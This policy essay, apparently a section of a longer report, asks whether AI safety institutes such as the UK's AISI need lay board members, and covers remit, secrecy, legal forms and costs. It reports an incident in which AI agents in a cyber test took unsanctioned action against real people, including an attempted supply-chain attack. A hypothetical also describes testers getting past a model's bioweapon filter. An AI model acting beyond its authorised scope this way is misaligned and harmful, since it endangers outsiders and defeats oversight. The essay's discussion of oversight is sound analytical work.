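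The ruling does not directly affect FINRA's governors, because FINRA is private and the president does not appoint them. But a private body like FINRA needs a government agency above it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, since private people may not use government power unsupervised. If a similar private body were set up for AI, the president could not dismiss its board, but the agency that supervised it might do whatever the president wanted.

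A requirement for lay members would survive the ruling better than protection from dismissal. Congress could presumably still require two members of a board to come from outside the field, and if the president dismissed one, the replacement would also have to be an outsider. But he could leave the seat empty. When Trump dismissed the two Democrats from the FTC, only Republicans were left, and the limit of three members per party did not force him to appoint anyone else. Congress could bar the board from making certain decisions unless a lay member is present, so that leaving the lay seats empty would inconvenience the president as well as the public.

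### Boards for regulators, directors for testers

The American texts and proposals mostly put a single director in charge of bodies that would test models and give advice, and several people in charge of bodies that would make rules for companies or punish them. The British plans are similar. ControlAI's licensing authority has a board, while the Tony Blair Institute's description of its technical body doesn't mention one. People seem to see boards as a way to control power over companies, and CAISI has hardly any of that power.

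Unlike the other bills, the Great American draft would give the center real power over companies and leave one person in charge of using that power.

The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each would have to hire a private auditor every six months to check its safety practices. The center's director would license the auditors, read their reports, order extra audits and revoke the licenses of auditors who did poor work. The director could also refer a developer to the attorney general, who could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's transparency rules.

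The auditors would have to decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Those include foreseeable and material risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Engineers can estimate how likely such an accident is, but a bus driver's opinion on how much benefit would justify the risk is worth as much as theirs. The draft leaves that judgment to auditors and to a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints.

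## Whether an institute that only tests and advises needs lay members

Most plans for AI safety institutes reserve boards for bodies with power over companies. An institute that only tests models and advises ministers may seem to need no board, let alone lay members. Anyone who wants lay members there has to show that testing and advising involve decisions in which the public has a stake.

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for such seats. The Ada Lovelace Institute has published parts of one, and so has AI Now, an American research group critical of the technology industry, but neither seems to have asked for lay members on an institute's board. A full version would need four premises:

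1. An institute makes choices that science alone does not settle.
2. The people those choices affect should share in making them.
3. A seat on the board is an effective way to share.
4. The costs are bearable.

The first two draw on published work. The other two are reconstructions, as are the objections and replies not attributed to a named person or group.

### The decision to leave out bias

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, his department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and fraud (UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 14 February 2025).

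Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Dame Chi Onwurah that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no survey, consultation or public dialogue. He also made a written statement to Parliament about the decision that day, but left out the claim about public expectations. He may have meant only that people would expect a body with "security" in its name to work on security.

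Kyle also gave the more practical reason that other parts of his department already dealt with bias. They ran a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems and had a programme on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their makers promise). A minister could reasonably divide the work like this without knowing what the public expected.

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 British adults, from late 2025. Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses of AI should face restrictions or bans on ethical or social grounds, even if they bring economic benefits. Respondents prioritised fairness as well as safety. But the poll was about regulation in general, so it does not show that Kyle was wrong about AISI. Somebody could care a great deal about biased AI and still want another organisation to look into it.

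The government denied that much had changed. Kyle said AISI's work would stay the same, and Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth insisted its focus had been on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with AISI's founding paper, in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made "societal impacts" such as bias one of four areas for early tests. Rishi Sunak had also promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

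The scientific evidence did not put bias in a separate category either. In his letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the danger that AI models might cause harm without anyone misusing them. That report classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

Outside experts wanted AISI to work on different things. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with it. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that AISI should spend less time on risk and more on helping organisations use AI. In 2026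 Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI make a "big bet" on a field such as verifying what AI agents have done. These people mostly disagree about what a small public body should do first, which an experiment could not settle.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept some social questions in its programme since the announcement. It has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters and on how much AI speeds up common office tasks, but none of its blog titles since February 2025 mentions bias.

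### What to test first and what to publish

Even when an institute's remit is settled, somebody has to choose which tests to run. Suppose a team has three weeks with an unreleased model and time for one thorough study. It could test whether the model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, or whether it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. The first harm is much less likely but could kill far more people. Scientists can try to estimate both probabilities, but they cannot calculate how much weight to give a small chance of a catastrophe compared with a near certainty of some deaths.

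A danger may also get attention because it is easy to measure. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) spoke to dozens of people who work on AI testing or on safety in other industries. They concluded that existing methods favour some kinds of risk over others and are particularly bad at assessing effects on minority communities. They also reported that many testers thought current practice suited companies better than the public.

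AISI sets no pass mark, but its staff must still interpret test results and decide whether to call one alarming or merely notable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)*, a review of the field, says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Developers have mostly set their own limits, and at least some have done so without asking anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored developers partly on whether they had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and gave one of them 0% on that criterion.

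AISI also has to decide what to tell the public. When it published its first results in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colours such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers could learn that a leading model had weak safeguards, but not whether it was one they used. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, planned to publish only some of its results and kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Its first public analysis of trends, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out two years after it started testing. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but they involved a judgement about how much the public needs to know.

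The main objection to the first premise is that the institute does not make the biggest of these choices. Kyle, not AISI's scientists, decided the scope, and a lay member of an AISI board could not have overruled him unless an Act gave the board control of the remit. This weakens the case for lay seats, but ministers do not choose every test or edit every publication, so the board would still have plenty to discuss. Its members could also have asked Kyle, before he acted, how he knew what the public expected.

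### Ministers, Parliament and the people affected

The second premise is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's founding principle that nobody can make decisions about AI legitimately without the views and experiences of the people it affects most. In August 2025 the institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

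In its poll, older people, people without a higher education and people less confident with technology were among those who most expected AI to affect them badly. Parker reports that they also felt least able to shape how AI is governed. Of all respondents, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

A minister could answer that people in Britain already share in such decisions by electing Parliament. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called keeping the country safe the government's first responsibility and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". If he gets it wrong, MPs can question him and voters can remove his government, but voters could not remove a lay member, who might hold eccentric views about AI and would not represent anyone in particular.

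This objection seems right about how much risk the country should accept. Three lay people on a board have no better claim to decide that than 650 MPs. But Parliament can only hold a minister to account for what it knows about and has time to examine. Kyle needed no vote to drop bias from AISI's work, and in 2026 Byrne had to complain before his committee could get a meeting with AISI. Few people will change their vote at a general election because of what AISI tests. Lay members could check that AISI looks for the risks people worry about and reports honestly what it finds, which is a smaller job and one that ministers are badly placed to do themselves.

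Another objection is that an adviser can't bind anyone. People can reasonably demand a say in the laws they have to obey, but a company can go ahead with a launch despite AISI's warning.

AISI's findings still have consequences. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, they inform policy and help companies decide how to release their models. If AISI does not look for a danger, ministers may not hear about it until it has hurt somebody.

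The tests can also affect people outside AISI. In 2026 the institute disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its researchers later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers the target relies on. AISI published an account of the incident and tightened its security.

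The people affected had not agreed to take part in an experiment. In medicine, ethics committees with lay members review research before it starts. An AISI board could do the same for the institute's riskiest tests. This may be the best reason for lay members at an institute with no power over companies, although campaigners do not seem to have made this argument.

AI Now argues for independence from industry. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, responded to the renaming by warning against superficial checks on AI for military and security use, and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". She had some reason for concern, since the press release announcing AISI's new focus also announced a government agreement with Anthropic. AI Now's argument supports disinterested members rather than lay members in particular. A retired judge or a professor of engineering with no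 ties to the industry would help insulate evaluation, as would a lay member with no shares or career in AI.

### Secrecy and a seat on the board

Much of what AISI knows is secret. Its staff may know how to get past the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, or what a company plans to launch next month. Lay members would need to see such material to vote on it, but they could not share it with the public whose interests they were appointed to protect.

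Security vetting covers a person's history, finances and contacts, so a bus driver can pass it as well as a professor can. It may take months, but the government could vet candidates before they joined. Board members also would not need every technical detail. To decide whether to publish a warning about a biological danger, they would need to know how serious it was, how sure the testers were and whether the warning itself would help a criminal, but they would not need instructions for making anything dangerous.

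Secrecy would still limit what lay members could achieve, because the public would have to take their word that the institute had behaved well. Their assurance would have some value if people trust them more than ministers or companies, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

If a board has only a few lay members, they may also defer to the experts around them. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework (2022)* lists unequal power among participants as a hazard of public engagement.

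### A dangerous result in an unreleased model

In a hypothetical case, an institute has a nine-member board made up of six specialists or officials and three lay members, who are a bus driver, a retired midwife and a shop manager. The institute's testers find that an unreleased model, due to launch in ten days, can guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The developer has added a filter to block such requests, but the testers got past it in 3 of 100 attempts.

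What the board could do about this would depend on the institute's legal form.

| Legal form | What the board could see | What it could decide | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | What ministers and the director allowed | Only what ministers had delegated to it | Nothing without ministers' agreement |
| Arm's-length body, legally separate from the department | The institute's results, subject to vetting and any agreement with the developer | Whether to test again and whom to warn, but not whether the launch goes ahead | A summary, unless the law or the agreement forbade it |
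| Regulator | The same results, plus documents it could legally demand from the developer | Whether to delay the launch or attach conditions, probably subject to appeal | Its decision and reasons, without the dangerous details |

In a directorate, the board would be an advisory committee, whatever its title. Even if all nine members wanted to warn the public, the minister could refuse. The lay members could then resign and say they had disagreed with a decision, but secrecy law would limit how much they could explain.

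At a separate arm's-length body, the board's vote would count. The three lay members could not win on their own, because a majority of the nine members is five. If the other six split four to two against publishing a warning, the lay members could join the two and win by five votes to four. If the six split five to one against, the warning would lose by five votes to four even with the lay members' support. The lay members would therefore decide the outcome only when the specialists disagreed, which is when the facts are least likely to settle the question.

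They would also have to consider access to the next model, which the developer gives voluntarily and might refuse if a warning appeared a week before this launch. As a compromise, the board might prefer to give the developer until the launch to repair the filter, and have the institute test it again and publish a summary afterwards. Security researchers often give software companies time to fix a flaw in the same way. A lay member might reasonably ask what would happen if the repair failed and the developer launched anyway. The board could only tell ministers and the public.

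A regulator's board would have to decide whether 3 failures in 100 were too many, weighing the danger of an attack against the good the model might do in hospitals, schools and laboratories. The developer could probably challenge the decision before a tribunal, so the board would need to give reasons that could withstand the arguments of the developer's lawyers. Outsiders commonly make decisions of this kind. For example, they are in the majority on the board of Britain's fertility authority.

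The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AISI and other regulators to have the power to block unsafe models, because it thinks testing means little without it. If Parliament gave AISI that power, the case for lay seats there would be much stronger. If Parliament instead created the separate regulator that the human rights committee wants, the regulator's board would decide whether a model could launch and AISI would supply the evidence, so campaigners who could win lay seats on only one of the two bodies should choose the regulator.

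### Speed and money

Boards often meet every month or two, but the model in the example was ten days from launch. A director who had to assemble nine people, brief them and wait for a vote might miss the best moment to warn the developer. AISI also competes for staff with companies that move fast, and having to write board papers would make its jobs less attractive to researchers.

A board could agree a testing plan once a year, instead of approving each test, and set a standing rule for emergencies. Under that rule, the director could warn the developer and the minister at once and explain the decision to the board within a week. The board would still decide less urgent questions, such as whether to publish and whether to spend more of next year's budget on risks to children.

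Paying all nine members £500 a day for 20 days a year would cost £90,000, or about 0.14% of AISI's annual funding of £66 million. The time senior staff spent preparing for meetings and training new members would be a greater loss. An institute with 200 staff could probably absorb this, but it would be harder for J-AISI, which had 31 staff in April 2026 and already complained of too many layers.

### Other ways to give the public a say

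An institute could set up a lay advisory panel without an Act. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the English health service should offer, set up a similar panel in 2002, a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public who advised on questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect a decision. A panel like this could tell AISI which harms worry people most, and its members could ask every few months what had happened to their advice. Ministers and directors could also ignore the advice. AISI does not appear to have tried such a panel.

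A commissioned public dialogue brings people together for a few days to learn about a subject and discuss it. In *AI Public Dialogues*, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, describes one it organised in September 2024 with 40 members of the public in Liverpool and Cambridge. AISI did not organise this dialogue. A specialist agency ran the workshops, AI experts took part, and the participants discussed AI in policing, education, health and energy.

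A citizens' jury is a smaller version, in which 12 to 24 people spend two to seven days on a question. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* recommends juries for clear questions, but notes that so few people may not reflect wider opinion. Before he wrote about public expectations, Kyle could have put a clear question to a jury, such as "Should AISI test AI models for bias?", and the answer would have given him at least some evidence.

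Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team* says that researchers who have run citizens' juries on other new technologies argue that the public can deliberate on AI too, so the technical nature of AI is not a good reason to skip them. A more serious problem is that governments may not act on the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute has found some hesitation about whether they are able or willing to do so, and a minister can easily leave policy unchanged once the jury has finished.

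The easiest option is to publish priorities and invite comments. AISI published a research agenda in May 2025 but does not appear to have held a formal public consultation on it. According to its founding paper, AISI was to seek input on the first agenda from "a broad range of partners", which suggests organisations rather than the general public. CAISI went further in one respect by opening its draft guidance for public comment in late 2026. However, comments on technical guidance tend to come from people paid to write them rather than from lay people.

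AISI has also studied public opinion. In September 2024 it published research on whether people want AI systems to behave more like humans. Participants gave their views on AI rather than on what AISI should do, but AISI could use the same method to ask about its own priorities. J-AISI held a public meeting in February 2026, but the subject was its testing tool.

Parliament could make some of this compulsory. Lord Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed an AI Regulation Bill that would create an AI Authority. His *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) describes clause 6 of the bill as promoting "meaningful citizen engagement". A minister would find it harder to drop a similar duty on AISI than a panel set up by choice. AISI would probably still decide how to carry out the duty, and an online survey might be enough to meet it.

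A board can also draw on wider public input. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models (2023)* suggests that AI companies have oversight boards with members chosen from the public by lottery. In another version, two or three board members would have to follow the decision of a citizens' assembly or a poll when voting on certain issues. This would answer the complaint that lay members represent nobody, but it would not work for secret test results, because the assembly could not see them.

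While AISI remains a directorate, a citizens' jury on its scope and an open consultation on its testing plan would probably achieve more than lay seats on a board that ministers could overrule, and both could start within months. But neither would involve a member of the public when the institute decides whom to tell about a result that is still secret. That would require lay board members with security clearance and a vote that ministers could not set aside.
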